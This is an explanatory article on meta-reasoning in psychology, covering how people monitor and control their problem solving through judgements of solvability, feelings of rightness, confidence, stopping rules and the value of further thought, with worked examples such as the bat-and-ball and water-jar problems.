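# Meta-reasoning: how people monitor and control their own problem solving, and whether AI can help them judge project risks

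## What does it mean to monitor and control your own thinking?

Meta-reasoning is the monitoring and control of one's own reasoning and problem solving. People working on a problem usually have some sense of how the work is going, and they use that sense to decide whether to continue, try another approach, ask for help or stop. Psychologists treat meta-reasoning as a branch of metacognition, the wider study of how people assess and direct their own learning, remembering and thinking.

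*Meta-Reasoning* (2017), the review article in which the psychologists Ackerman and Thompson set out the field's current framework, illustrates monitoring and control with an invented case. An engineer is asked to design a bridge. She has done similar jobs before, so she judges that she can do this one, and begins. She searches her memory for building materials, common designs, ground conditions and prices, looking for a combination that will meet her client's requirements. Her first design feels only moderately right, so she looks for a better one. The second is better, but she is still not confident enough to settle on it. After more thought she realises that the design will go over budget, which is what had been bothering her. She now has a strong sense of error, so she calls a colleague to ask about other materials. With different materials she gets both the strength and the price she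 needs, and she is confident enough to stop and move on to her next project.

Some of this is work on the bridge, such as recalling prices and drawing up designs. The rest is monitoring and control. Monitoring means assessing how well one's thinking is going, will go or has gone. The engineer is monitoring when she believes early on that she can do the job, feels lukewarm about the first design and later senses an error. Control means starting, continuing, changing or stopping mental effort in response. She controls her thinking when she looks for a second design, picks up the phone and decides that the work is done.

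Ackerman and Thompson also consider a case in which she works for several days and cannot reconcile everything the client wants. She then has to judge whether anybody could. If someone else might, she should pass the job on or get help. Otherwise, she should tell the client to drop a requirement.

### The object level and the meta level

The standard vocabulary for monitoring and control comes from Nelson and Narens's work on memory in *Metamemory* (1990). They divided mental processes into two levels. The object level does the task itself, such as recalling, inferring or designing, and the meta level assesses and directs the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions down to the object level. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking doesn't reveal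 what is happening at the other end, so control needs a separate channel for monitoring.

Their meta level also contains a model of the object level, roughly a running mental picture of where the work stands. Halfway through designing the bridge, the engineer might think that her second design is nearly good enough but that something about it is wrong. Monitoring updates this picture, and she acts on it. The object level has no model of the meta level, and Nelson and Narens thought this asymmetry essential. When two heads of department discuss their departments, they inform each other on equal terms, so neither is at a meta level to the other. A meta level must also be able to act on the information it receives.

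If people base decisions on what they believe about their own thinking, a mistaken belief should lead to wrong decisions even when the thinking itself is fine. *Metacognition*, a textbook chapter by Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi, describes an experiment in which Metcalfe and Finn tested this with word pairs. People studied half the pairs once and the other half three times, then took a recall test. In a second round the experimenters swapped the numbers, so everyone ended up studying every pair four times. Recall was now equal for the two halves, but people still judged that they knew the original three-times half better, presumably because they had done better on it in the first test. When asked what they would like to study again, they picked the other half. Since they remembered both halves equally well, the choice must have come from the judgement.

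### Where the thermostat comparison stops fitting

Writers on metacognition often compare it to a thermostat. Ackerman and Thompson's handbook chapter *Meta-Reasoning* (2017) uses the comparison to explain that monitoring runs in the background, as a thermostat tracks a room's temperature without anyone attending to it. The chapter also uses it to explain that the output of monitoring starts or stops mental effort, just as a thermostat switches a furnace on or off.

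The comparison stops being useful here, because a thermostat contains a thermometer and people have nothing like it for the quality of their own thinking. They cannot directly "read" that quality, as *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* (Ackerman, 2019) puts it. They infer it from cues, which are pieces of information that tend to go with being right, such as how quickly an answer came or how familiar the material looks. A thermostat that worked this way would guess the temperature from, say, how long the furnace had been running. The guess would often be decent, but on a very cold night it would be badly off, and nothing inside the device would reveal the error.

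Fiedler and colleagues report that learners treat the time they have spent on an item as a sign of how hard it is, and so of how likely they are to forget it. Here the judgement follows from the effort, so monitoring and control influence each other. Someone who has struggled with a design for a week may trust it less as a result.

The engineer also decides for herself how much confidence is enough, whereas a thermostat stays at the 20 degrees somebody set. People change that standard. Fiedler and colleagues describe learners who settle for less confidence under time pressure and hold out for more when they badly want to succeed. The engineer also has more options than on and off, as her phone call shows.

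### From memory to reasoning

Research on monitoring began with the observation that people who cannot recall a name often insist that they know it. In 1965 the psychologist Hart tested such claims and found that people who failed to recall an answer were more likely to pick it out later from a set of options if they felt they knew it. Nelson and Narens, who started their own research a decade later, found this hard to reconcile with the memory theories of the day, because it was unclear how anyone could check on a memory they could not retrieve.

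The word "metacognition" came later. Proust (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Metacognition*, credits it to the child psychologist John Flavell, who coined it in the 1970s along with "metamemory". Flavell used it to mean knowledge about thinking, including one's own, and saw it as closely related to understanding other people's minds. Proust traces a second tradition to a 1960 book by Miller, Galanter and Pribram, *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, which analysed action as a loop of comparing the present state with the desired one, acting on the difference, and comparing again until the two match. Nelson and Narens's model belongs to this second tradition. It defines metacognition by its role in regulating thinking, regardless of what the person believes about minds.

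Researchers in the two lines still disagree over whether monitoring requires beliefs about one's own mind. Proust cites a study in which 20-month-old children turned to a caregiver for help selectively, when they could not remember where a toy was. Children of that age do not yet talk about mental states, so they seemed to be monitoring their memory without any theory of memory. Sceptics answer that children could behave this way simply by learning which actions bring rewards. The disagreement matters less for adults solving problems, because they plainly do both kinds of monitoring. The engineer could state and defend her belief that she is good at bridges, but she felt uneasy about the second design before she could give a reason.

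For a long time, nearly all the evidence came from memory tasks, typically lists of word pairs such as KING and CROWN, or general-knowledge questions. Ackerman and Thompson drew on this work to address a gap in research on reasoning. Most theories of reasoning assume that people stop thinking once they are satisfied with an answer or decide that they cannot find one, but do not explain what makes them satisfied. To answer that question, Ackerman and Thompson applied the two levels from memory research to reasoning, and others have since extended their framework. In *Metareasoning*, Ball and Richardson (2025) introduce a collection of 13 articles that includes work on how people judge the originality of their own ideas and on reasoning in teams, where members have to monitor each other and the group as well as themselves. The research on teams is still mostly conceptual, and almost all the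 experiments concern one person working alone.

Reasoning is harder to monitor than memory. Recalling the word paired with KING is a single step that takes seconds, and "crown" either comes to mind or doesn't. Designing a bridge takes days and many steps, so the engineer has to keep revising her estimate of how she is doing, and the later steps can feel smooth even when she made a mistake in an early one. She also has to construct an answer instead of retrieving one from memory, and the answer she constructs can be coherent but wrong.

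A short logic problem from Ackerman and Thompson's chapter shows how this happens. The premises are that some of the artists are beekeepers and all of the chemists are artists, and the task is to work out what follows. It doesn't follow that every beekeeper is a chemist, because some or all of the beekeepers could be artists who aren't chemists. But a person might naturally picture a row of chemists who are all artists, some of whom also keep bees, and in that picture every beekeeper is a chemist. The picture has no gap or contradiction that would prompt them to look for another. Whether they look depends on whether they feel satisfied, and that feeling comes from the picture they already have.

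Many reasoning tasks also have no single correct answer. Ackerman and Thompson conclude that reasoners probably have few ways other than cues to assess their work. That seems right for someone thinking unaided, but it is less true of an engineer, who can calculate a load, check a price list or call a colleague.

### Well-defined and ill-defined problems

How much outside checking is possible depends on the problem. A well-defined problem is one whose starting point, permitted steps and test of success are all fixed in advance. Water-jar puzzles, which psychologists often use in the laboratory, are a clean example. Jar A holds 3 litres and is empty. Jar B holds 5 litres and has 2 in it. Jar C holds 9 litres and is full. By pouring from jar to jar, the solver has to end with nothing in A, 3 litres in B and 8 in C. The answer takes three pours:

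| Step | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Pour B into A | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Fill A from C | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Pour A into B | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Anyone can confirm that this is right by reading the last line. By then, it no longer matters much whether the solver felt sure or doubtful along the way.

A problem is ill-defined when nobody has fixed its goal, permitted steps or test of success in advance. Suppose a town library wants to start delivering books to people who cannot leave home. It might aim to reach as many readers as possible or to reach the loneliest, and those aims could call for different services. It could use volunteers or a courier firm, charge a fee or not, and start with one district or the whole town. After a year, two members of staff could look at the same figures and disagree about whether the service had worked. SERC's teaching resource *Well structured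 versus Ill structured problems* distinguishes the two kinds by what the solver produces, which is a right answer for a well-defined problem and a claim with an argument to justify it for an ill-defined one.

Well-structured and ill-structured problems differ by degree. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon lists features that make a problem well structured and allows that a problem may have only some of them. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. Simon adds that how well structured a problem is depends partly on the solver's abilities, so a task that confuses a newcomer may be fairly well structured for someone with the right methods.

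Most real projects mix the two. *Why We Need to Distinguish Problem Solving Types in Information Systems Design* gives the example of a company choosing a product's packaging, where estimating the cost of each design may be well structured but most of the rest takes judgement. In the bridge project, there is a definite answer to whether a design exceeds the budget, but not to whether it is the best design for this client and this river. The engineer's one strong sense of error came from the budget, which gave her a clear test. A doubt about whether the client had asked for the right kind of bridge would have been much harder to settle.

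### How sure am I, and how far can I trust it?

People partway through a problem can usually say how sure they feel. Judging how well that feeling predicts whether they are right requires comparing it with facts from another source.

Nelson and Narens based their method on this distinction. They wrote that early astronomers took what they saw through a telescope for the truth, whereas a specialist in optics studies the telescope itself to find out what it shows accurately and what it distorts. They proposed to treat people's reports about their own minds as the specialist treats the telescope. If someone reports being 90 per cent sure, that is good evidence of what they have to go on when deciding whether to stop, but it may be poor evidence of whether their answer is right.

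One of Nelson and Narens's findings shows how much people can overestimate their own learning. Students had to keep studying each item on a list until they were sure they would get every item right in a coming test, but they recalled only 49 per cent. They had just one study session per item, and Nelson and Narens left open whether the gap would persist with repeated sessions, since people do manage to learn things thoroughly in ordinary life.

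The other, odder finding is that people can apparently have a steady, definite feeling of knowing with little in memory to base it on. In experiments that began in 1976, people studied pairs of numbers and words once each and then judged which ones they would later recognise. If someone rated one pair above a second and the second above a third, they nearly always rated the first above the third, and they gave much the same answers when asked again. Yet these judgements barely predicted what they would recognise. For a while Nelson and Narens likened their subjects' self-knowledge to a fun-house mirror, which shows the same distorted image every time. They eventually decided that the pairs had barely entered long-term memory, so people had little to monitor.

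Researchers measure how reliable confidence is in two ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. Resolution is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. Both measures require known correct answers, which exist for the water-jar puzzle but not for the library's delivery service. The service's planners also have to agree on what they are confident of before they can ask whether their confidence is justified.

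## What do people sense about a problem from first glance to final answer?

Ackerman and Thompson describe six judgements that people can make at different stages of solving a problem. Each is an estimate of the chance of success or failure. In their example, an engineer designing a bridge makes five of them, and would make the sixth only if she gave up. People form most of these judgements spontaneously, but to study them, a researcher has to interrupt at the right moment and ask for a rating.

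| Judgement | What the person estimates | How researchers measure it | Decision it may guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial judgement of solvability | Whether the problem has a solution, or one they could find, going by a brief look | A quick yes or no before any attempt | Start, skip the problem or get help |
| Feeling of rightness | How right the first answer to come to mind feels | A rating straight after a fast answer | Keep the answer or rethink it |
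| Intermediate confidence | The chance that the answer they are now considering is correct | A rating every few seconds during the work | Carry on, change approach or stop |
| Feeling of error | Whether something has just gone wrong | A rating after answering | Go back and look for the mistake |
| Final confidence | The chance that the answer they chose is correct | A rating, often a percentage, at the end | Give the answer, say "don't know" or ask for help |
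| Final judgement of solvability | After giving up, the chance that the problem has a solution all the same | A rating, or a choice of "unsolvable" | Get help or drop the problem |

The right-hand column is mostly hypothesis. Ackerman and Thompson list the effects of these judgements on decisions as a topic for future research, and some rows have much better evidence than others.

### First glance

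People who misjudge whether a problem can be solved may spend hours on one that has no solution, or give up on one they would have solved.

In *Initial judgment of solvability in non-verbal problems*, Lauterman and Ackerman (2019) studied these first impressions with Raven's matrices, which are common in intelligence tests. A matrix is a three-by-three grid of figures that follow rules along the rows and columns. The bottom right figure is missing, and the solver picks it from eight options. They made unsolvable matrices by switching some of the figures around, which broke the rules but kept every figure in view.

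People first saw thirty matrices, half of them scrambled, for up to four seconds each and without the answer options. They judged by gut feeling whether each had a solution. Four seconds is far too short to work out the answer, and Lauterman and Ackerman reported in a published correction that 0.3 per cent of answers came that quickly. Afterwards people worked through all thirty with no time limit, choosing either one of the options or a button marked "unsolvable".

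When people quickly judged a matrix solvable, they tended to spend longer on it, to end up treating it as solvable and to feel more confident in their answer. But their quick judgements also followed the difficulty of the original matrix, which had nothing to do with whether a solution existed. People were inclined to judge an easy matrix solvable even after scrambling had left it with no solution, and to judge an intact hard one unsolvable.

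The judgements carried some information about solvability, but not reliably. People could tell intact matrices from scrambled ones when the scrambling was slight, but not consistently when it was heavier. This is surprising, because a badly broken pattern should be easier to spot. But in a later study with the same matrices, *Initial judgment of solvability* (2023), people did better than chance on the heavily scrambled ones.

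The later study found a narrower link with effort. People still spent longer on unsolvable matrices that they had first judged solvable, but this first judgment made no clear difference to time spent on solvable ones, and it no longer predicted confidence. In a second experiment, people had two seconds to look at three words, such as PINE, CRAB and SAUCE, and judge whether there was a fourth word that went with all of them (here, APPLE). Those first impressions predicted neither the time people later spent nor their final judgment. The best evidence that a mistaken first impression goes with wasted effort therefore comes from one kind of visual puzzle.

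### The first answer that comes to mind

People often think of an answer before they have considered whether the problem is solvable. The standard example is the bat-and-ball problem. Someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10 in total. The bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and the task is to work out the ball's price. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

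The feeling of rightness is how right that first answer feels. To measure it, researchers need to catch the answer before the person has had time to reconsider, and they do this with the two-response method. With the bat-and-ball problem it would go like this:

1. The person reads the problem and gives the first answer that comes to mind, say 10 cents. A deadline, or a second task that occupies their memory, makes it hard to do anything else.
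2. They rate how right the answer feels.
3. They confirm that it really was the first answer they thought of. Researchers usually discard the trial if it wasn't.
4. The problem appears again, and the person takes as long as they like to give a final answer, which may be the same one.

The researcher now has the rating, the time spent rethinking and a record of whether the answer changed. Ackerman and Thompson cite good evidence that asking for a quick answer first doesn't affect the final one.

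Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook added the feeling-of-rightness rating to this procedure in 2011. They found that when the first answer felt less right, people spent longer rethinking it and changed it more often. *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019) describes one of their experiments, which used problems where a personal description points to one answer and the statistics point to another. In one well-known problem of this type, a group contains 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and a man picked from it at random enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. He sounds like an engineer but is more likely to be a lawyer. When the description and the statistics conflicted, people's first answers felt less right than when the two agreed, and people rethought them for longer and changed them more often.

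The pattern has held up well. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) gave 40 students 48 short logic problems, each with two premises and a conclusion to accept or reject. Students rated how right their first answer felt, averaging 3.9 out of 7 for answers they later changed and 5.4 for those they kept. They spent about 20 seconds rethinking the answers they changed and 11 seconds rethinking those they kept.

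Stewart and colleagues also tested whether people were judging the speed of their thinking or the time it took to respond. On half the trials they slowed the computer mouse, which added about three seconds to the physical act of answering. Ratings barely changed (5.12 with the normal mouse, 5.10 with the slow one), so the feeling seems to depend on how the answer comes to mind.

More thinking didn't mean better answers. With the normal mouse, students were right 62.7 per cent of the time at first and 63.1 per cent after rethinking. People tend to reconsider an answer when their feeling of rightness is weak, but they may change a right answer to a wrong one as easily as the reverse.

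### Getting warmer

While people work on a problem, researchers can track their intermediate confidence by asking for a rating every few seconds. Confidence tends to rise until people answer, and the first rating is a good predictor of how long they will take.

Older research asked people to rate their "warmth", which, as in the children's game, is how close they feel to the solution. Intermediate confidence concerns an answer the person already has in mind, but people can rate warmth before they have one. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, used these ratings to test whether some solutions really come suddenly. In one of their insight problems, a prisoner's rope is half as long as he needs to climb down from a tower. He divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. The solution is that he split the rope lengthwise, and there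 seems to be little to work through before seeing it.

In their main experiment, students tried such puzzles and a set of school algebra problems, with up to four minutes for each. Every 15 seconds they marked a line running from cold to hot. On the algebra problems they solved, warmth rose gradually. On the insight problems it stayed fairly flat until the solution came. The difference was real but far from absolute. The correlation between the type of problem and how gradually warmth rose was 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a first experiment, which compared insight problems with multi-step puzzles, the correlation was 0.26.

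Before starting, the students had also ranked the problems by how likely they thought they were to solve them. The rankings had some predictive value for algebra (a correlation of 0.40 with success) but almost none for insight problems (0.08). The students were too optimistic about both kinds. They expected to solve 73 per cent of the algebra problems but solved 55 per cent, and expected to solve 59 per cent of the insight problems but solved 34 per cent. The share of all the students who solved a problem predicted an individual's success much better than the student's own ranking did, with correlations of 0.60 for algebra and 0.77 for insight.

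The same article describes an earlier experiment of Metcalfe's. On 78 per cent of the puzzles and anagrams that people solved, warmth rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before the answer. It rose more gradually before wrong answers, so a sense of steady progress on this kind of problem was, if anything, a bad sign.

Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining an insight problem, for a given person, as one where warmth jumps at the end. Insight would then be sudden by definition, so the evidence depends on their having sorted the problems beforehand. They admitted that their sorting criterion was loose, since they relied on other writers' labels and felt free to leave out puzzles that people in earlier experiments said they had to grind through. Even so, the results give some reason not to treat a lack of felt progress as proof that a solution is far away. An engineer who feels stuck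 may be getting nowhere, like the algebra student, or seconds from the answer, like the puzzle solver, and she can't tell which from her sense of warmth.

### Sensing a mistake, answering and giving up

People sometimes notice their own mistakes without anyone telling them. Researchers have tested this with trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem, and with a simpler task in which people see three numbers, such as 12, 21 and 30, and say whether the middle one is the average of the others. Ackerman and Thompson report that the feeling of error was stronger after wrong answers than after right ones.

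That is encouraging, but the people in these experiments couldn't correct anything, so nobody knows whether the feeling would have made them try. It is also unclear whether a feeling of error is different from a very weak feeling of rightness. One difference may be that a feeling of error can come with a reason, as the engineer's did when she thought of the budget.

People's confidence in their final answers can be only a faint sign of whether they are right. Ball and Richardson describe experiments in which Mata (2023) compared trick questions with general-knowledge questions. People were more confident in their right answers to the trick questions than in their wrong ones, so they had some sense of their errors. But they were about as confident in wrong answers to trick questions as in right answers to general-knowledge questions. Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem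 may feel a little less sure than someone who worked out the correct answer, 5 cents. But they can't make that comparison, and they feel about as sure as they do when they get an ordinary factual question right.

If no answer comes, the person has to make a final judgement of solvability. Researchers know least about this judgement, partly because many reasoning experiments don't let people give up. The matrix studies did, through the "unsolvable" button, but this is a crude measure because participants could only pick an option or declare that there was no solution. An engineer can also conclude that a colleague might solve a problem she couldn't.

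The 2023 study also asked people how confident they were after they had tried a problem and declared it unsolvable. For both matrices and word puzzles, they were just as confident when the problem had a solution as when it didn't, so their confidence was no guide to whether they were right. For the matrices, people were less confident if they had been told at the start that most of the matrices were solvable.

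### One kind of thinking or two?

Researchers developed the idea of a feeling of rightness as part of a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. Type 1 is fast and automatic and makes few demands on working memory, which holds information in mind during a task. Type 2 is slow and deliberate and depends on working memory. In the standard version, Type 1 thinking produces a default answer, such as 10 cents, and Type 2 thinking may or may not step in to correct it. This version didn't explain what determines when deliberate thinking starts. Thompson proposed that it depends on the feeling of rightness, so people keep the first answer if it feels right and start to deliberate if it doesn't.

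Ball and Richardson report that in a study by Bago and De Neys (2019), most people who gave the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem after reflection had already given it at the first step, under severe time pressure or with their memory occupied. The study used the two-response method to test the standard version, which implies that people who get the problem right usually begin with the wrong answer and then correct it. Other studies have found similar results. When Szaszi and colleagues (2017) asked people to think aloud, most of those who answered correctly stated the right answer from the outset, and many who started with the wrong one reflected on it and kept it.

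Byrd and colleagues (2023) found something closer to the standard picture. They also had people think aloud, but used trick questions that need no arithmetic. One asks what you would light first if you walked into a dark room with a single match and found an oil lamp, a newspaper and some wood. The answer is the match. Most correct answers involved reflection, and most of the tempting wrong ones didn't.

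These findings conflict less than they seem to. Byrd and colleagues measured whether people reflected, while Bago and De Neys measured whether people's answers were already right before they had a chance to reflect. Someone who thinks of the match at once and then checks for a catch would count as reflective in the first study and as intuitively correct in the second. The studies also used different questions, which may explain some of the gap. But Bago and De Neys's results do rule out the simple view that intuition produces errors and reflection corrects them.

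De Neys revised the theory in 2023 to fit the evidence. In his account, fast thinking can produce more than one answer at once, and one of them may come from a "logical intuition", a grasp of simple mathematical or logical principles that has become automatic. In the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents and 5 cents would both feel somewhat right. If one intuition is much stronger, the person gives that answer and moves on. If the two are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain, which triggers deliberate thinking.

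This would explain why people who give the wrong answer often seem to have noticed that something was wrong. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* (Białek, 2023) describes experiments by De Neys comparing problems that have a tempting wrong answer with similar ones where the tempting answer is right. People were slower and less confident on the first kind, even when they went with their intuition. A part of the brain involved in holding back responses was also active whether they answered correctly or not, as if they had suppressed a rival answer in both cases.

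Experiments by Ferreira and colleagues (2022), which Ball and Richardson also describe, complicate that reading. Ferreira's team changed the lawyers-and-engineers problem so that the psychologists interviewed two lawyers and two engineers. The make-up of the original group was now irrelevant, so anyone who understood the statistics should have ignored it. People still slowed down and lost confidence when the description clashed with the original numbers. So the hesitation shows that two considerations are competing, but not that either reflects a sound grasp of logic.

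Some theorists think there is only one kind of thinking, which varies in speed and complexity. Ackerman and Thompson argue that most of their framework would still hold if this were true. Some answers would still come faster than others, and people would still keep some first answers and change others. A theory would still have to explain when they keep or change an answer, how long they spend deciding and how satisfied they are at the end. The findings from the two-response method would also stand, because the method only requires a faster answer and a slower one.

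The argument is convincing as far as the measurements go. A single-process theory would rule out interpreting the feeling of rightness as a switch between two systems. A weak feeling would lead to more thinking of the same kind, and we would have no reason to expect the extra thinking to be more logical. That fits the study by Stewart and colleagues, in which students were hardly more accurate after rethinking.

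### Do the judgements cause the decisions?

Whichever theory is right, the framework assumes that people act on these judgements. Metcalfe and Finn's word-pair experiment showed that they do so for memory, so Ackerman calls the link between judgement and action causal there, but uses weaker words for reasoning. Ackerman writes that the feeling of rightness is "associated with" rethinking, that first impressions of solvability "predict" the time people invest, and that confidence predicts whether they look for more information before deciding.

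The difference matters because a hard problem could cause both the doubt and the delay. If tangled premises slow down the first answer, that answer will feel less right, and the problem will also take longer the second time. People might then rethink for longer even if the feeling had no influence. Later experiments by Thompson and colleagues went beyond correlation by using problems where a mental shortcut made certain answers come faster. Those answers felt more right, and people reconsidered them less. But the experiments changed ease and feeling together, so either could have led people to reconsider less.

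Wang and Thompson tried to separate the two. Students judged 32 logic problems each. After each answer, they saw a question containing an arbitrary number, such as whether their chance of solving the problem correctly if they saw it again was higher or lower than 80 per cent. The number came after the answer, so it couldn't affect how easily the answer had come. The students then rated how right their answer felt and said whether they wanted to try the problem again.

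High numbers (80 or 90) led to higher ratings than low ones (10 or 20), but had no effect on which problems people wanted to redo. The ease of answering predicted that choice. In the second experiment, for instance, people wanted to redo 24 per cent of the problems they had answered slowly and 16 per cent of those answered quickly. Wang and Thompson concluded that the experience of ease drives the choice, and that changing the rating alone makes no difference.

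That may be right, but the test was weak. The numbers moved the ratings by only two or three points out of 100, while the answers people wanted to redo were rated eight to ten points lower than the rest, so the shift may have been too small to show up in their choices. People also asked to redo only a fifth to a third of the problems, and never had to do them again. The evidence for ease also has a weakness. Wang and Thompson included problems that people reliably took longer to answer because the premises allow more than one picture of the situation. In three of the four experiments, this made no overall difference to what people wanted to redo. In a similar experiment on memory by Yang and colleagues (2018), arbitrary numbers did change both people's predictions of what they would remember and their choices of what to study again.

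The 2023 study provided a comparable test of first impressions of solvability, almost by accident. Some people were told that a third of the problems had solutions and others that two thirds did, when the true figure was always half. Those who expected more solutions judged more problems solvable at first glance. With the matrices, they were also more likely to treat a problem as solvable in the end, yet they spent no longer on the matrices than the other group. If first impressions controlled effort directly, they should have worked longer.

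Writers on the subject aren't always so cautious. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* treats the feeling of rightness as a trigger for deliberate thinking. The theory proposes this, but experiments have yet to establish it. The difference matters in practice because if the feeling itself prompts people to check their first answers, making them less sure of those answers should make them check more. But if the difficulty of the problem causes both the feeling and the checking, it might only make them less sure.

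## What makes people keep thinking, change approach or give up?

The simplest possibility is that people think until they feel sure enough. In Nelson and Narens's account of learning, a student sets a target, such as being 80 per cent sure of remembering each word, and studies each word until their confidence reaches it. A problem solver who did the same would stop at the same level of confidence whether the answer took ten seconds or ten minutes.

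In most experiments, however, people are usually less confident in the answers that took them longest. A fixed confidence target also can't explain why people give up on problems they can't solve, because their confidence would never reach it.

### A target that falls as time passes

Ackerman proposed the Diminishing Criterion Model to explain both facts, and published it in full in 2014. In the model, people stop working on a problem when their confidence reaches a target, which they lower the longer they work, or when they reach the longest time they are willing to spend on any one problem. Someone might insist on being 80 per cent sure of an answer that comes within ten seconds, accept 50 per cent after a minute, and hand in whatever they have after two. Their confidence rises as they work, but the target falls, so they end up less confident in slow answers than in quick ones.

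Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, tested this by giving 44 students 30 word puzzles of the PINE, CRAB, SAUCE kind. The students rated their confidence three seconds after a puzzle appeared, every 15 seconds after that, and again when they answered. Confidence rose as they worked, but was still lowest for the answers that took longest. In one group, students began the second-quickest quarter of their puzzles with an average confidence of 33 per cent and kept thinking. On the slowest quarter, they gave their answers at the same average confidence. It looks as if they lowered their standard for answering, but the lowest point on the scale was labelled "I still have no idea", so some of the early ratings probably came from students who had no answer to give yet.

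Half the students could click "don't know" instead of handing in an answer they doubted. Nineteen of the 22 did so at least once, but the pattern remained. Ackerman and Thompson report that final confidence could be as low as 20 per cent even when people had this option. The pattern also appeared with 12 trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem, where only 6 of 20 students ever clicked the button. These results fit a falling target, but people may also be less confident in slow answers simply because they were hard to produce. The experiments can't fully separate the two explanations.

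The evidence for a time limit comes mainly from memory research. In *The puzzle of study time allocation for the most challenging items*, Undorf and Ackerman (2017) asked students to learn word pairs at their own pace and to estimate their chance of recalling each one. Students spent longer on pairs they were moderately sure of than on pairs they were very sure of, but among the pairs they doubted, they spent about as long on the nearly hopeless ones as on the hard ones. Ackerman later put the boundary at about 50 per cent confidence, with study time related to confidence only above it.

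A time limit would produce this result, because students would reach it on all the difficult pairs. In a rival model, people drop an item once they stop making progress, so they would abandon the hopeless pairs sooner. When Undorf and Ackerman raised the reward for some pairs from one point to five, students spent longer on both the hopeless and the hard ones, as if they had extended the limit. But the students studied each pair for only a few seconds, and the 50 per cent boundary may not apply to an engineer's week of design work.

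The target doesn't fall in every task, either. In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) reanalysed answers to general-knowledge questions, such as how many keys a piano has, and found that people were no less confident in their slow answers than in their quick ones. Attempts to explain why tasks differ in this way have had inconsistent results.

### Giving up

In the 2014 model, people give up only when they run out of time. Ackerman's 2026 study adds a third stopping rule, a minimum confidence below which people give up however long they have been working. Most of the 596 participants answered verbal analogies or general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, then chose to submit or decline each answer. In most conditions a correct answer earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and declining cost nothing. People declined at an average confidence of roughly 30 to 47 per cent, and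 this level was not clearly related to the time they had spent. The study found no sign of a sunk-cost effect, in which people become less willing to quit the more they have put in.

The evidence doesn't quite show that the minimum is constant. In the statistical test, Ackerman treated an average correlation of up to 0.30 as equivalent to none, but the correlations between time and confidence for submitted analogies were only about −0.3 to −0.5. The minimum was also higher when the confidence scale started at 25 per cent than when it started at zero.

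People scored higher when they could decline to answer. On the general-knowledge questions, those who had to submit an answer every time averaged −5.8 points, and those with a "don't know" button averaged 10.8. But people used the option less than they could have. In one condition they began with the full bonus, lost money for each wrong answer and gained nothing for a right one, so they would have earned the most by declining every question immediately. Only one person in 63 did so. The others may have cared about their reputation on the recruitment website or found the questions interesting.

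People also take the odds of success into account. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) told people accurately how likely a problem was to be solvable, then gave them water-jar problems that had no solution. People kept trying longer when the stated chance was higher and when there were more possible arrangements of the water to explore.

People can give up on a problem sooner when they expect to see the solution. In *On the prospect of knowing*, Risko, Huh and colleagues (2017) found this among students solving anagrams. The students seemed unaware of the effect.

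Some people give up more readily than others, and they aren't necessarily weaker solvers. Law, Stankov and Kleitman (2022), in *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering*, gave 176 people, mostly psychology students, three visual tests with an option to decline. People who declined often on one test were somewhat more likely to do so on the others, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.32 for two pairs of tests and no reliable link for the third. Those who declined more often tended to have higher cognitive ability (a correlation of 0.26) and, more weakly, better academic results and a more methodical style of making decisions. How often people declined was almost unrelated to their confidence on other tests (0.04).

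Law and colleagues conclude that giving up may be a sensible way to avoid errors and wasted effort. That is plausible, but the correlations are weak and don't show that giving up improved anyone's results. In Ackerman's experiments, the people who declined most often gave fewer correct answers on the same task, presumably because more of the questions were too hard for them. We therefore can't learn much from how often someone gives up unless we also know which problems they gave up on.

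Changing approach means dropping one method but continuing to work on the same problem, and there is less research on it. The closest experiments concern switching between tasks. In *Discretionary Task Interleaving* (Payne, Duggan and Neth, 2007), people made words from two sets of letters and could switch between the sets whenever they liked. They switched often and spent more time on the set that yielded more words. But after finding their last word, they waited longer before leaving the poorer set than the richer one. Long gaps between words are normal with a poor set, so people may have taken longer to notice that they had run out of words.

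### When is more thinking worth the cost?

The standard account of when people should stop comes from artificial intelligence. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald argued in 1991 that a computer program should treat thinking as an action with costs and benefits. It should think further only if the expected improvement in its decision is greater than the cost of the thinking. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have since applied the idea to people. The quantity to calculate is the value of computation:

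**Value of computation = expected value of the best choice after thinking − expected value of the best choice now − cost of thinking**

Suppose that option A is worth 100, and option B is worth either 160 or 20 with equal chance. B is worth 90 on average, so A is the better choice without further thought. Now suppose that a test would reveal B's value. Half the time it would show that B is worth 160, and you would choose B. The other half it would show that B is worth 20, and you would keep A and get 100. The expected result with the test is (160 + 100) ÷ 2 = 130, which is 30 more than without it, so the test is worth running if doing so takes less than 30 off the result.

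Thinking is rarely as reliable as that test. If the test were right only four times in five, a good result would raise B's expected value to 132 and a bad one would lower it to 48. You would still choose B after a good result and A after a bad one, but the expected value of your choice would be 116, so the test would be worth at most 16.

A test is valuable only because it could change the choice. If B were worth either 160 or 110, it would beat A in both cases, so even a free and perfect test wouldn't improve the decision. Similarly, another soil survey can't help the engineer choose her foundations if she would use the same ones whatever it found.

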